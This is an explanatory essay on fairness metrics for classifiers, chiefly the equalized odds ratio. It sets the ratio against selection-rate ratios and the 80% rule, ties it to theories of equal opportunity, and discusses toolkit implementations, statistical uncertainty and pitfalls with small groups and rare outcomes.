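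One of those conflicts appears in Cole's example. To give people who would succeed the same chance of admission in both groups, the institution has to set a cut-off of –0.02 for the minority group and 0.81 for the majority group, on a scale where the majority average is 0. A minority applicant and a majority applicant who both score 0.5 have the same predicted performance, but the institution admits the first and rejects the second. In 1966 the psychologist Robert Guion had defined unfair discrimination as giving people with equal probabilities of success unequal chances of being hired, so by his definition Cole's cut-offs are unfair. Cole compares people who would in fact succeed, while Guion compares people whose prospects look the same at the time of the decision.

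### Which ideal of equal opportunity?

Philosophers disagree about what equal opportunity requires, mostly about how far back in a person's life it applies. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) compare the main accounts with fairness measures for classifiers.

Formal equality of opportunity, or "careers open to talents", is the least demanding account that prohibits discrimination. It requires selectors to judge applicants only on attributes relevant to the position, regardless of how they acquired them. If prejudice keeps women out of higher education, an employer that asks men and women for the same degree still satisfies formal equality. The equalized odds ratio fits this account well because it takes the labels as given. Screener 1 passes because its TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, whatever the reason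 that group B has fewer qualified applicants. The fit is not exact, because formal equality also prohibits selectors from using group membership, and equal TPRs may require separate cut-offs for each group, as in Cole's example.

The American political philosopher John Rawls proposed a more demanding principle, "fair equality of opportunity". It requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their social background. Suppose group B has fewer qualified applicants because its members went to worse schools. On Rawls's account, they lost their fair chance before they applied, and Screener 1 does not restore it.

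Heidari and colleagues nonetheless prove that equalized odds is a form of Rawlsian equality if the label is what people deserve. They define a person's advantage as what the person receives minus what they deserve. Rawlsian equality then requires people who deserve the same to have the same chances of each level of advantage, regardless of background. Qualified applicants deserve 1, so their advantage is 0 if selected and –1 if rejected. Unqualified applicants deserve 0, so their advantage is 1 if selected and 0 if rejected. Rawlsian equality therefore requires the selection rate for each label to be the same in every group, which is equalized odds.

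If everyone is equally deserving, the same reasoning leads to equal selection rates. The two measures therefore depend on different assumptions about what people deserve, and an auditor can't test either with a confusion table. Heidari and colleagues consider the assumption behind equalized odds doubtful in many cases, because labels describe present conditions, which past injustice may have shaped. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) argues more generally that stating fairness in mathematical terms hides these moral commitments from the measures' users.

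The economist John Roemer goes further than Rawls and would judge people's efforts against those of others from the same background. Heidari and colleagues illustrate this with four job applicants. Alice has five years of education, Anna has three, Ben has seven and Bob has five. A Rawlsian rule of the kind they formalize would give Alice and Bob the same prospects, because both have five years. Roemer's rule would give Alice and Ben the same prospects, because each has the most education among applicants of their own gender.

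Roemer's rule requires that people at the same rank in their group have the same chance of selection, so the groups must also have the same overall selection rate. Screener 1 would therefore fail the rule. On this account, the selection-rate ratio measures equal opportunity better than the equal-opportunity metric does.

That conclusion holds only if the difference in qualifications comes from circumstances that people did not choose. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* gives the example of an internship that requires fluent English and Spanish. Every student had the chance to take Spanish classes, but many Hispanic students speak the language at home and did not need them. A student who turned down the classes is disadvantaged partly by choice, and so has a weaker complaint than someone whose school never offered Spanish, even though both would be labeled unqualified.

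### Is a selector responsible for earlier disadvantages?

A defender of the metric can reply that a company is responsible only for its own decisions. It didn't run the schools, and it cannot make up for unequal childhoods when it reads CVs. On this view, a company that gives equally qualified applicants equal chances has done its part, and governments are responsible for the remaining inequality.

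*Relative notions of fairness*, a later chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, offers some support for this reply. On what the chapter calls the narrow view of equal opportunity, an employer that hires people with the necessary training is not to blame for unequal hiring rates between groups. Rawls's account, which the chapter calls the broad view, mainly concerns the design of basic institutions such as schools, and taxpayers pay to meet it. Neither view requires a company to change a screener that treats equally qualified people equally.

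The chapter also describes a middle view, on which selectors must avoid perpetuating past injustice and should discount some of the differences in qualifications it caused. Taken to its limit, this view would have a bank make a large loan to someone who can't repay it. The view is more plausible for a university, which can teach students what their schools did not. Roemer describes such disagreements as being about "when the competition starts". An employer filling a senior post can reasonably assume that the competition began years ago, but a university, or an employer hiring trainees, is often deciding who gets the chance to become qualified.

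The defender's reply is therefore strongest when a selector doesn't influence who is qualified, and weaker when one selector's decisions become the next one's labels. Someone who doesn't get a first job lacks the experience that the next employer counts as a qualification, so each employer can equalize its TPRs while the difference in base rates persists.

The metric does not even cover everything a selector does. *Relative notions of fairness* points out that a classifier's error rates stay the same if a random half of one group decides not to apply. Suppose the company discouraged a random half of group B from applying, leaving 150 qualified and 350 unqualified applicants. Screener 1 would shortlist 120 of the qualified applicants and 35 of the unqualified ones, still 80% and 10%. Neither equalized odds nor the selection-rate ratio would reveal that the company had discouraged applicants.

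The reply successfully defends the company, but it narrows what we can claim for the metric. Equal TPRs show that one selector gave people with the same label the same chance, but not that those people had equal opportunities in Rawls's or Roemer's sense.

### Why equal false positive rates need a separate argument

The argument for equal true positive rates is that qualified people have an equal claim to selection. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, but the argument doesn't support this requirement, because unqualified people have no such claim.

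One possible reason is that selection benefits people whether or not they are qualified. Screener 2 selects 29% of unqualified applicants in group B and 10% in group A. Unqualified applicants in group A could object that the screener is more lenient towards unqualified people in group B, even though neither deserves a place. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think that such complaints usually matter less than those of people who were wrongly refused. They add that the harm from excessive leniency depends mainly on the total number of errors, not on how they are divided between groups. For example, an employer that interviews 250 unqualified people wastes the same time whichever group they come from.

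The effect of a mistaken selection on the person selected also matters. An unqualified applicant who is shortlisted loses an afternoon at most, but a borrower who can't repay ends up in default. Equal FPRs in lending may therefore distribute a harm equally rather than a benefit. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows that equal opportunity, which requires equal TPRs, also distributes benefits equally only under certain conditions. For example, if qualified people are equally well off whether selected or rejected, a gap in TPR leaves nobody worse off.

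A better reason to equalize FPRs is that equal TPRs alone do not prevent careless selection. A screener could shortlist 240 of the 300 qualified applicants in group B and 350 of the 700 unqualified ones. Its TPR for group B would be 80%, the same as for group A, so it would satisfy equal opportunity and pass an audit that checked only TPRs. But only 41% of the people it shortlisted from group B would be qualified, compared with 89% from group A, and group B would get an even worse track record than with Screener 2.

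But equalized odds can reduce a lender's profit, as Hardt and colleagues estimated using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. A lender that equalized only the TPR across four racial groups kept 92.8% of the maximum possible profit, while one that equalized both rates kept 80.2%. The scores predicted repayment more accurately for white borrowers than for the other groups. Under equal opportunity, the lender can use that extra accuracy to refuse more white borrowers who would default. Under equalized odds it can't, because its decisions for every group can be only as accurate as those for the group that is hardest to predict. Equalized odds also made the lender more cautious overall, so people of every race who would repay were slightly less likely to get a loan.

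Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in the higher cost, because the lender, unlike the borrowers, can reduce it by finding better data on the groups it predicts badly. They add that equalized odds gives the lender a much stronger incentive to do so than equal opportunity does, because under equalized odds the cost of predicting a small group badly does not shrink with the group's size.

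## Calculating the equalized odds ratio

Equalized odds requires that people with the same label have the same chance of selection in every group. Hardt and colleagues write it as

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1

where Ŷ is the decision (1 means selected), A is the group and Y is the label (1 means qualified). With y = 1 the equation compares true positive rates, and with y = 0 it compares false positive rates. Put another way, someone who already knows an applicant's label learns nothing more about the decision from knowing the applicant's group.

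The definition also covers scores. If a score satisfies equalized odds, so does any decision made by applying a single cut-off to it, so a developer can move the cut-off without a new audit. The definition applies to any number of groups and labels. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025), a paper on correcting language models that outsiders can't inspect, gives the formula for that case. Among people with the same label, the share the classifier puts in each class must be the same in every group. A screener that sorted applicants into "reject", "reserve list" and "interview", with three matching labels, would have six independent rates to compare in each group instead of two.

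The condition is exact equality, which real data almost never show. The equalized odds ratio measures how close a classifier comes. Fairlearn calculates it as follows:

1. Find the TPR and the FPR of each group.
2. Divide the lowest TPR by the highest.
3. Divide the lowest FPR by the highest.
4. Report the smaller of the two results.

| Screener | Rate | Group A | Group B | Lowest ÷ highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
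| 1 | TPR | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
| 1 | FPR | 10% | 10% | 1.00 |
| 2 | TPR | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| 2 | FPR | 10% | 28.6% | 0.35 |

Screener 1 has an equalized odds ratio of 1.00, and Screener 2 has a ratio of 0.35. Their selection-rate ratios were 0.69 and 0.84, so the two measures rank the screeners in opposite order, and only Screener 2 passes the 80% rule.

The 0.35 comes from the unqualified applicants, among whom group B has the higher FPR. Qualified people in group B have three-quarters of the chance that qualified people in group A have, but someone who sees only the 0.35 might think they have about a third. An audit that gives the ratio should therefore also give each group's TPR and FPR.

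### One rate or two, the worst or the average

Software offers several other ways to turn the same four rates into one number:

| Figure | Screener 1 | Screener 2 | Value for equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds ratio | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Mean of the TPR and FPR ratios | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Equal opportunity ratio (TPR only) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Equalized odds difference | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
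| Average absolute odds difference | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Average odds difference | 0 | –0.007 | 0 |

An auditor first has to decide whether to count the FPR. Fairlearn's user guide recommends equalized odds if false positives matter about as much as true positives, and equal opportunity if a mistaken selection does much less harm than a missed one. Equal opportunity arguably suits shortlisting, but leaving out the FPR hides careless selection. The careless screener described earlier, which matches group A's TPR but shortlists half of group B's unqualified applicants, has an equal opportunity ratio of 1.00 and an equalized odds ratio of 0.20.

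Researchers sometimes leave out the FPR because of the task. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) describes a way to give biased reasoning less weight when a language model makes a decision. It reports only TPR gaps for its test on a data set of short biographies, because that test has four possible answers. The general definition of equalized odds covers such tasks, so leaving out the FPR was a choice.

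Auditors who use both the true positive rate and the false positive rate then have to combine the two ratios. Fairlearn takes the smaller ratio by default and offers the mean as an option. The mean is less strict, because a good result on one rate partly offsets a bad result on the other.

The average odds difference in AIF360, the IBM toolkit, is much more forgiving than that. Its formula is

½ × [(FPR of B – FPR of A) + (TPR of B – TPR of A)]

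where B is the group that the user marks as unprivileged. The differences keep their signs, so they can cancel. For Screener 2 the FPR difference is +0.186 and the TPR difference is –0.200, which gives –0.007, almost the perfect score. If a screener shortlisted 10% of the qualified applicants in group B and 80% of the unqualified ones, exactly the reverse of group A, it would score 0.

AIF360's documentation nevertheless interprets 0 as equality of odds, and the Alan Turing Institute's *Average Odds Difference*, a guide to the metric, calls 0 perfect fairness under equalized odds. Both are wrong, because a classifier can also score 0 without satisfying equalized odds. A user complained on AIF360's *Issues* page in April 2024 that the toolkit wrongly presents the metric as a relaxed form of equalized odds. The metric is the difference between the selection rates that the two groups would have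 if half of each group were qualified. It adjusts for base rates, but like the 80% rule, it lets a classifier make up for rejecting qualified people in a group by selecting unqualified ones.

Fairlearn's maintainers noticed the problem when a contributor proposed adding an average. In the public discussion of the proposal, *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, one maintainer asked whether preventing such cancelling wasn't the whole point of separating the two rates. They settled on an average that ignores the signs. AIF360 has an equivalent, the average absolute odds difference, which is 0.19 for Screener 2. Another participant in the discussion generally advised calculating the error rates separately, because this makes any trade-off visible.

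### Ratio or difference

Auditors can compare the groups' rates by dividing them or subtracting them. Mahoney, Varshney and Hind (2020), in *AI Fairness*, a guide to AIF360, wrote that the two versions "essentially convey the same information" and that auditors could choose whichever their readers found more comfortable.

Screener 2 is a counterexample because its equalized odds difference and ratio come from different rates. The difference is 0.20, the gap in TPR, which is slightly larger than the FPR gap of 0.186. The ratio is 0.35 and comes from the FPR. An auditor using the difference would therefore tell the company that its worst disparity is in rejecting qualified people, while one using the ratio would say it is in shortlisting unqualified people.

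Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, worked out how the two are related. If the rates in two groups are M₀ and M₁, then

1 – ratio = difference ÷ the larger of M₀ and M₁

The larger rate is at most 1, so 1 minus the ratio is at least as big as the difference between the rates. A classifier with a ratio of 0.8 or more therefore has a difference of 0.2 or less, but a difference of 0.2 or less doesn't guarantee a ratio of 0.8. For example, false positive rates of 2% and 1% differ by only 0.01, but their ratio is 0.5. If a false positive means wrongly labeling someone a likely criminal, people in one group face twice the risk.

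To see how often this matters, Yeh and colleagues generated 1.5 million random models for each of several settings, using data on reoffending and on political lies. When they compared groups by overall accuracy, the difference and the ratio nearly determined each other. When they compared false positive or false negative rates, models with the same difference could have very different ratios. They recommend the ratio unless there is a reason to prefer the difference in a particular application. They also asked five research teams why their earlier fairness papers had used differences, and all five said that previous work had used them.

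The recommendation is sound for anyone setting a limit, but the difference gives the number of people affected. Among 700 unqualified applicants, rates of 2% and 1% mean 14 and 7 people, a difference of 7. A ratio of two small rates is also unstable. Differences remain common in evaluations of language models. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026), for instance, uses Fairlearn to calculate the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps between Black and white people.

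### More than two groups

With several groups, Fairlearn divides the lowest rate of any group by the highest, so the TPR ratio and the FPR ratio may come from different pairs of groups. Suppose that group C has 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants, and that Screener 2 shortlists 90 of the qualified applicants and 10 of the unqualified ones. Group C now has the highest TPR, 90%, so the TPR ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.67 (60% ÷ 90%). Its FPR, 10%, is between those of groups A and B, so the FPR ratio is still 0.35.

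Fairlearn can also compare each group with all applicants together. With only groups A and B, Screener 2 shortlists 250 of 1,200 unqualified applicants, an overall FPR of 20.8%. Group A's FPR is 10%, so the ratio is 0.48 instead of 0.35. The gap looks smaller because the overall rate includes both groups and so falls between their rates.

AIF360 compares one privileged set of people with one unprivileged set, and the user may put several groups in each. If an auditor put groups B and C together as unprivileged, their joint TPR would be 270 ÷ 400, or 67.5%, and the TPR ratio to group A would be 0.84. This would hide group B's own ratio of 0.75, because group C has a higher TPR. An auditor using AIF360 should run a separate comparison for each group.

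### Borrowing the 0.8 cut-off

Many people use 0.8 as the lowest acceptable equalized odds ratio. Wiśniewski and Biecek (2021) made it the default threshold in *fairmodels*, their package for the R programming language. The package compares each group with a privileged group on five rates: selection rate, TPR, FPR, precision and accuracy. For each rate, it divides the group's figure by the privileged group's, and the model passes if the result is between 0.8 and 1.25.

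Wiśniewski and Biecek argue that a classifier can rarely treat groups exactly alike, so some margin is necessary. They take the size of the margin from the four-fifths rule and apply it to all five metrics, though they acknowledge that the rule concerns selection rates. Users can change the margin.

The results for the two screeners are odd. Screener 1 passes four of the five checks, failing only on selection rates, the one comparison for which the 1978 Guidelines set the 80% figure, while Screener 2 passes only on selection rates. Screener 2's accuracy is 68% in group B and 85% in group A, a ratio of exactly 0.80, which is just outside the permitted range.

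The Guidelines do not mention true or false positive rates, so a classifier does not pass or fail any legal test by having an equalized odds ratio above or below 0.8. Fairlearn's guide denies that the four-fifths rule has any validity outside US federal employment law. Watkins and colleagues objected to turning the rule into a general-purpose metric even for selection rates. Applying the 0.8 threshold to error rates departs further from the rule's original use.

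The cut-off also treats the two kinds of error very differently. Group A's TPR is 80% and its FPR is 10%. At those rates, a screener would shortlist 240 of the qualified applicants in group B and 70 of the unqualified ones. It could reject 47 more of group B's qualified applicants and still have a TPR ratio above 0.8, but shortlisting 18 more of the unqualified ones would bring its FPR ratio below 0.8. Few employers would consider interviewing 18 more unqualified applicants worse than rejecting 47 more qualified ones.

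Some cut-off may still be useful, and there are at least three ways to justify one.

The first is a statistical test of whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. The R function *eval_eq_odds* resamples the data 2,500 times to estimate how much the error rates vary, then tests both gaps together, with a correction for making two tests. This suits small audits. But in an audit of hundreds of thousands of people, even a gap of half a percentage point would be statistically significant, and the test doesn't show whether a gap that small matters.

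A second approach is to derive a limit from how the metric itself behaves. Briscoe and Gebremedhin (2024), in *Facets of Disparate Impact*, propose an index that subtracts each group's base rate from its selection rate and then compares the groups. They derived a limit of 0.3 in either direction from the index's standard deviation over all possible confusion tables, and they add that the limit should be tighter for classifiers that are better than random. Screener 2 selects 5 percentage points less than the base rate in group A and 8 points more in group B, so its index is 0.13, well within the limit. This limit at least has a derivation, whereas Holistic AI gives no reason for the range of –0.1 to 0.1 that it calls acceptable for the average odds difference (*holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff*). But the limit identifies results that would be unusual among arbitrary classifiers, and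 such results are not necessarily unfair.

The third approach bases the limits on harm. The company could decide in advance how many more qualified people it is willing to reject than it would at the other group's rate, and set separate limits for the TPR and the FPR. Screener 2 rejects 60 more qualified people than it would at that rate. The company should also compare Screener 2 with the alternatives. Screener 1 has an equalized odds ratio of 1.00 and a better shortlist, so Screener 2 would be hard to defend even if its ratio were 0.85.

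### An example from hiring research

Many evaluations of hiring software still rely on selection rates. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), which compares general language models with a model built for hiring, measures fairness with the impact ratio. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of measure, with results detailed enough to calculate an equalized odds ratio.

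Peña and colleagues built a tool that scores CVs, using 24,000 synthetic profiles with equal numbers of men and women. The text part of the tool was BERT, a small language model from 2018. Each profile has a fair score, based only on qualifications such as education and experience, and a second score that marks women down. The researchers trained one version of the tool on each set of scores and had each version shortlist its top 500 candidates from a test set. They then counted how many of the 500 candidates with the best fair scores were on each shortlist.

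| BERT version trained on | Men on shortlist | Women on shortlist | Selection-rate ratio | TPR, men | TPR, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair scores | 243 | 257 | 0.946 | 76.8% | 79.6% |
| Biased scores | 347 | 153 | 0.441 | 87.6% | 54.8% |

The qualifications given to the tool did not include gender. It learned to recognize women from the wording of their biographies and reproduced their lower marks. Training on the biased scores reduced the TPR ratio from 0.96 to 0.63. A version using RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, gave a similar result, with TPRs of 83.6% for men and 56.0% for women.

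Peña and colleagues do not report false positive rates, but we can infer them from their other figures. Of the 500 best candidates, 250 were men and 250 were women. The biased version shortlisted 219 of those men and 137 of those women, so the rest of its shortlist was 128 men and 16 women who were not among the best. If the test set had as many men as women, as the full data set does, the FPR ratio is 16 ÷ 128, or 0.13, which is also the equalized odds ratio. The version trained on fair scores has an equalized odds ratio of 0.88.

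Peña and colleagues apply the 0.8 threshold only to the selection-rate ratio, and justify using it there on the grounds that men and women in their data are equally qualified. They set no threshold for the TPR. The biased version also did worse by the employer's standard, finding 71.2% of the best candidates compared with 78.2% for the fair version.

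## When a ratio misleads: small groups, rare outcomes and which outcome is counted

A ratio doesn't show how many people the auditor counted. If an employer selects 3 of 10 applicants from one group and 5 of 10 from another, the selection-rate ratio is 0.60, which fails the 80% rule, though chance could easily produce that gap in groups this small. If it selects 4,500 of 10,000 and 5,000 of 10,000, the ratio is 0.90, which passes, although the gap is almost certainly not due to chance.

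### Could the gap be chance?

Fisher's exact test, one of the tests that US courts use, calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. In the small example, the employer selected 8 of 20 people. If group membership made no difference, every set of 8 would be equally likely. The most even split, four from each group, would come up 35% of the time. Every other split is at least as uneven as the observed 5 and 3, so the p-value is 0.65. For the two groups of 10,000, chance would produce a gap of five percentage points less than once in 100 billion tries.

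A high p-value does not show that an employer treats two groups equally, because a test on small groups can miss a large gap. If each group has ten applicants and the employer selects five from one group, Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.05, the usual cut-off, only if the employer selects nobody from the other. If it selects one person, the ratio is only 0.20, but the p-value is above 0.05. Even the larger of the two firms that Raghavan and Kim imagined, which hired 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, has a p-value of about 0.14. In large audits, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant, so courts consider the size of a gap as well as its significance.

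A confidence interval shows both. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) compares two ways to calculate one for a ratio of rates. The log-ratio method works as follows for Screener 2, which selects 380 of 1,000 people in group B and 450 of 1,000 in group A:

1. Take the natural logarithm of the ratio: ln(0.844) = –0.169.
2. Calculate its standard error: √(1/380 – 1/1,000 + 1/450 – 1/1,000) = 0.053.
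3. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction: –0.274 to –0.064.
4. Convert back from logarithms: 0.76 to 0.94.

This treats the 2,000 applicants as a sample of the people the screener will go on to judge. The interval excludes 1, so group B's lower rate is unlikely to be due to chance. But it includes 0.8, so the company can't be confident that the screener's true ratio passes the 80% rule.

The direct method puts the interval around the ratio itself and gives 0.76 to 0.93, almost the same as the log-ratio method. The two methods differ more in small samples. For 3 of 10 against 5 of 10, the log-ratio interval runs from 0.19 to 1.86, while the direct one starts below zero, which is impossible for a ratio of two rates. The housing article recommends the log-ratio method for samples of about 50 or fewer and the direct method, which is slightly more cautious, for larger ones.

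### Why the equalized odds ratio is noisier

The equalized odds ratio splits each group into qualified and unqualified people, so its rates have smaller denominators than selection rates do. The table gives log-ratio intervals for both screeners.

| Screener | Rate | People counted, A and B | Lower ÷ higher | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selection rate | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.61 to 0.77 |
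| 1 | TPR | 500 and 300 | 1.00 | 0.93 to 1.07 |
| 1 | FPR | 500 and 700 | 1.00 | 0.71 to 1.41 |
| 2 | Selection rate | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.76 to 0.94 |
| 2 | TPR | 500 and 300 | 0.75 | 0.68 to 0.83 |
| 2 | FPR | 500 and 700 | 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.47 |

A value above 1 means that the other group may actually have the lower rate. Screener 1's false positive rates are identical in the sample, yet the true ratio could be as low as 0.71. This uncertainty comes mostly from the small numerators. Screener 1 selects only 50 unqualified people from group A and 70 from group B, so a handful more or fewer would change the ratio noticeably. The denominators also contribute, but they matter less, since the true positive rate (TPR) has a narrow interval even though it uses only 800 people.

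Dividing the lower rate by the higher adds to the problem, because a random gap in either direction pushes the ratio below 1. If Screener 1's true false positive rate (FPR) were 10% in both groups, about one audit in five with these numbers of applicants would still find an FPR ratio below 0.8, and therefore an equalized odds ratio below 0.8. If both groups had a true selection rate of 45%, an audit of the same size would almost never find a selection-rate ratio that low. An auditor should therefore give separate confidence intervals for the TPR ratio and the FPR ratio. To have at least 95% confidence that both intervals are correct, the auditor should use 2.24 standard errors instead of 1.96.

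An interval also shows which verdicts are fragile. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, audited several models repeatedly on the same records, changing only how the computer ran them, for example by storing numbers less precisely. Of the 60 pass-or-fail verdicts on a small language model and two simpler kinds of model, 17 had an interval that contained the pass mark. The changes reversed 6 of those 17 and none of the other 43.

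### Counting rejections instead of selections

Suppose an employer selects 98% of group A and 90% of group B. The ratio of selection rates is 0.92, which comfortably passes the 80% rule. The same decisions reject 2% of group A and 10% of group B, and the ratio of those rates is 0.20. Group B's selection rate could fall to 78.4% and still pass, though its members would then be rejected almost eleven times as often as group A's.

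Gastwirth (1992), in *Employment Discrimination*, describes a lawsuit, *Council 31 v. Ward*, in which the ratio depended on which outcome was counted. In 1985 a state agency in Illinois laid off 130 of its 1,512 black employees (8.6%) and 87 of its 2,900 white employees (3.0%). The employees' side compared the layoff rates, which gave a ratio of 0.35. The employer compared the shares who kept their jobs, 91.4% and 97.0%, which gave 0.94. By Fisher's test, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance is less than one in a million. Yet if all 217 people laid off had been black, 86% of black employees would still have kept their jobs, and the agency would have passed the 80% rule by the employer's measure. The trial court ruled for the employer without a trial, but the appeals court reversed that ruling.

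The 1978 Guidelines count only selections, but Gastwirth notes that the Supreme Court has looked at both selection and rejection rates without indicating when to use each. In housing cases, where the policy usually harms the people it affects, lawyers generally compare rejection rates and treat a ratio of 1.25 or more as the warning sign. The housing article points out that this test is not equivalent to the 80% rule, even though 1.25 is 1 ÷ 0.8. An employer that selects 98% of one group and 90% of another passes the 80% rule but fails the 1.25 test, because its rejection rates of 2% and 10% have a ratio of 5. An employer that selects 2% and 1.5% fails the 80% rule, with a ratio of 0.75, but passes the 1.25 test because it rejects nearly everyone in both groups.

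The equalized odds ratio has the same weakness, because it depends on whether selections or rejections are counted. Screener 2 selects 80% of qualified people in group A and 60% in group B, a TPR ratio of 0.75. It selects 10% and 28.6% of unqualified people, an FPR ratio of 0.35. The equalized odds ratio is the smaller of these, 0.35, and comes from the unqualified applicants. If rejections are counted instead, the screener rejects 20% and 40% of qualified people, a ratio of 0.50, and 90% and 71.4% of unqualified people, a ratio of 0.79. The equalized odds ratio is then 0.50 and comes from the qualified applicants. Published formulas differ in which outcome they count. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018), for example, gives intervals for ratios of true positive and true negative rates, so an auditor using it would get the 0.75 and the 0.79 but not the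 0.35.

The size of the difference between two rates, the p-value from Fisher's test and the odds ratio used in statistics don't depend on which outcome the auditor counts. For example, selection rates of 98% and 90% correspond to odds of 49 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the odds ratio is 0.18 for both selections and rejections. The odds ratio is harder to interpret, though, and readers easily mistake it for a ratio of probabilities. When most people get the good result, the simplest remedy is to report the rejection ratio next to the selection ratio.

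### Rare outcomes

A strict screener might shortlist 95% of qualified applicants in both groups, 0.1% of unqualified applicants in group A and 0.3% in group B. The two FPRs differ by only 2 per 1,000 unqualified applicants, but their ratio is 0.33. The screener's equalized odds ratio is therefore slightly worse than Screener 2's 0.35, even though it makes far fewer mistakes in both groups.

The same happens with selection rates when an employer is very selective. Raghavan and Kim compare a firm that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first firm fails the 80% rule with a gap of half a percentage point, while the second passes with a gap of 17 points. They doubt that the first firm, whose process affects far fewer black applicants, is the greater threat to equal opportunity.

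Yeh and colleagues, who generally prefer ratios, worked out when the choice between a ratio and a difference hardly matters. If both rates lie between *a* and *b* and differ by *d*, then

d ÷ b ≤ 1 – ratio ≤ d ÷ (a + d)

If two groups' rates differ by 5 percentage points and both are between 40% and 70%, their ratio must be between 0.89 and 0.93, so either the difference or the ratio will do. If both rates are between 1% and 41%, the same difference can give a ratio anywhere from 0.17 to 0.88.

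In simulations by Yeh and colleagues, when a model did not receive people's group as an input, the gaps in its error rates between groups were usually limited anyway, but the ratios still covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. A developer may therefore keep a promise to hold the difference below some limit without doing anything about fairness. Yeh and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports the difference also report the ratio. Their proofs cover two groups at a time, and they accept that a particular law or application may call for the difference.

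Some researchers confuse the ratio of selection rates with the difference between them. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) presents the four-fifths rule as a limit of 0.2 on the difference. Under that version, an employer that selected 15% of one group and 5% of another would pass, although the ratio is 0.33.

A ratio is also least reliable when outcomes are rare. With 1,000 unqualified applicants in each group, the strict screener's FPRs are based on one false positive in one group and three in the other, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.62. The auditor would need about 4,200 unqualified applicants per group for the interval around a ratio of 0.33 to exclude 1.

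If a classifier selects nobody, the ratio is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Yeh and colleagues count two zero rates as equal, which is sensible, but one selection in each group can then change the ratio sharply. Briscoe and Gebremedhin start with groups of 6 and 18 people in which nobody gets a promotion, and treat the ratio as 1. When they add one qualified person to each group and promote those two people, the rates become 1 in 7 and 1 in 19, and the ratio falls to 0.37.

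US regulators have tried using both the ratio and the gap in percentage points. In 2020 the Labor Department's contract-compliance office issued rules that set a scale for each. A ratio below 0.7 made a finding of practical significance "very likely", and the office was unlikely to act on a gap of two points or less. The scale for gaps was for employers with low selection rates, where the ratio can fall below 0.8 although very few applicants are affected. Under that scale, the office would probably not have acted against the firm that hired 2% and 1.5%.

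### The more groups, the lower the ratio

When an audit compares the lowest and highest rates among several groups, one or both often come from small groups, because small groups' rates vary most by chance. A group with one unqualified member has an FPR of either 0% or 100%. This can badly distort the result. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports that one model's equalized odds difference on US defendants was 1.000, the worst possible, but 0.296 without two groups, one of seven people and the other of one person.

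Chance alone can lower the ratio even when no group is tiny. Suppose a screener has a true selection rate of 40% in each of ten groups. The lowest observed rate divided by the highest will typically be about 0.5 if each group has 30 members, and about 0.9 if each has 1,000. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, divided 5,000 simulated people into between 5 and 150 equal groups. Every summary they tested, including the ratio and the difference between the extremes, exaggerated the true disparity, and the exaggeration grew with the number of groups. An auditor who compares people across 15 age bands and 40 language groups may therefore conclude that the classifier treats languages less equally, even if the true disparities are the same.

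The usual way to get an interval for such a summary is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data at random, with replacement, and recalculates the figure each time. Lum and colleagues show that this can fail badly, because the observed rates already differ partly by chance and resampling adds more chance variation. They tested the method on the variance of the rates between 100 groups. When all the groups truly had the same rate, the 95% intervals never contained the true value in 1,000 attempts. When the groups differed, the intervals contained it 10% to 15% of the time. A correction that subtracts both sources of chance variation raised this to between 93% and 99.7%.

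The correction changed the conclusion on real data as well. Lum and colleagues trained a model on 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. The ordinary intervals showed a clear disparity in TPR between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected ones included zero. The TPRs may still have differed, since the smallest age group had only about 15 people in the test set. The method also does not produce a corrected equalized odds ratio, because it measures how widely the rates vary across groups, not the gap between the highest and lowest.

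Testing each group separately makes false alarms more likely. Ten independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 40% chance of producing at least one, so auditors commonly divide 0.05 by the number of tests. The housing article's study of occupancy limits in San Diego found a disparity with a p-value of 0.026, which was no longer significant after this adjustment.

### What to report beside the ratio

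One safeguard is a minimum group size. Zhang and Chu require 100 records for a selection rate, and at least 30 people with a positive label and 30 with a negative one for error rates. These minimums are reasonable but too low for rare outcomes. If the FPR is 10%, 30 unqualified people yield about three selections, and even a ratio of exactly 1.00 between two such groups has an interval from 0.22 to 4.6. Ferrara and colleagues have a better rule for selection rates. They use the ordinary large-sample test only if at least 30 people were selected and 30 rejected, both inside the group and outside it. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method that starts by treating all rates as equally plausible, then updates on the counts.

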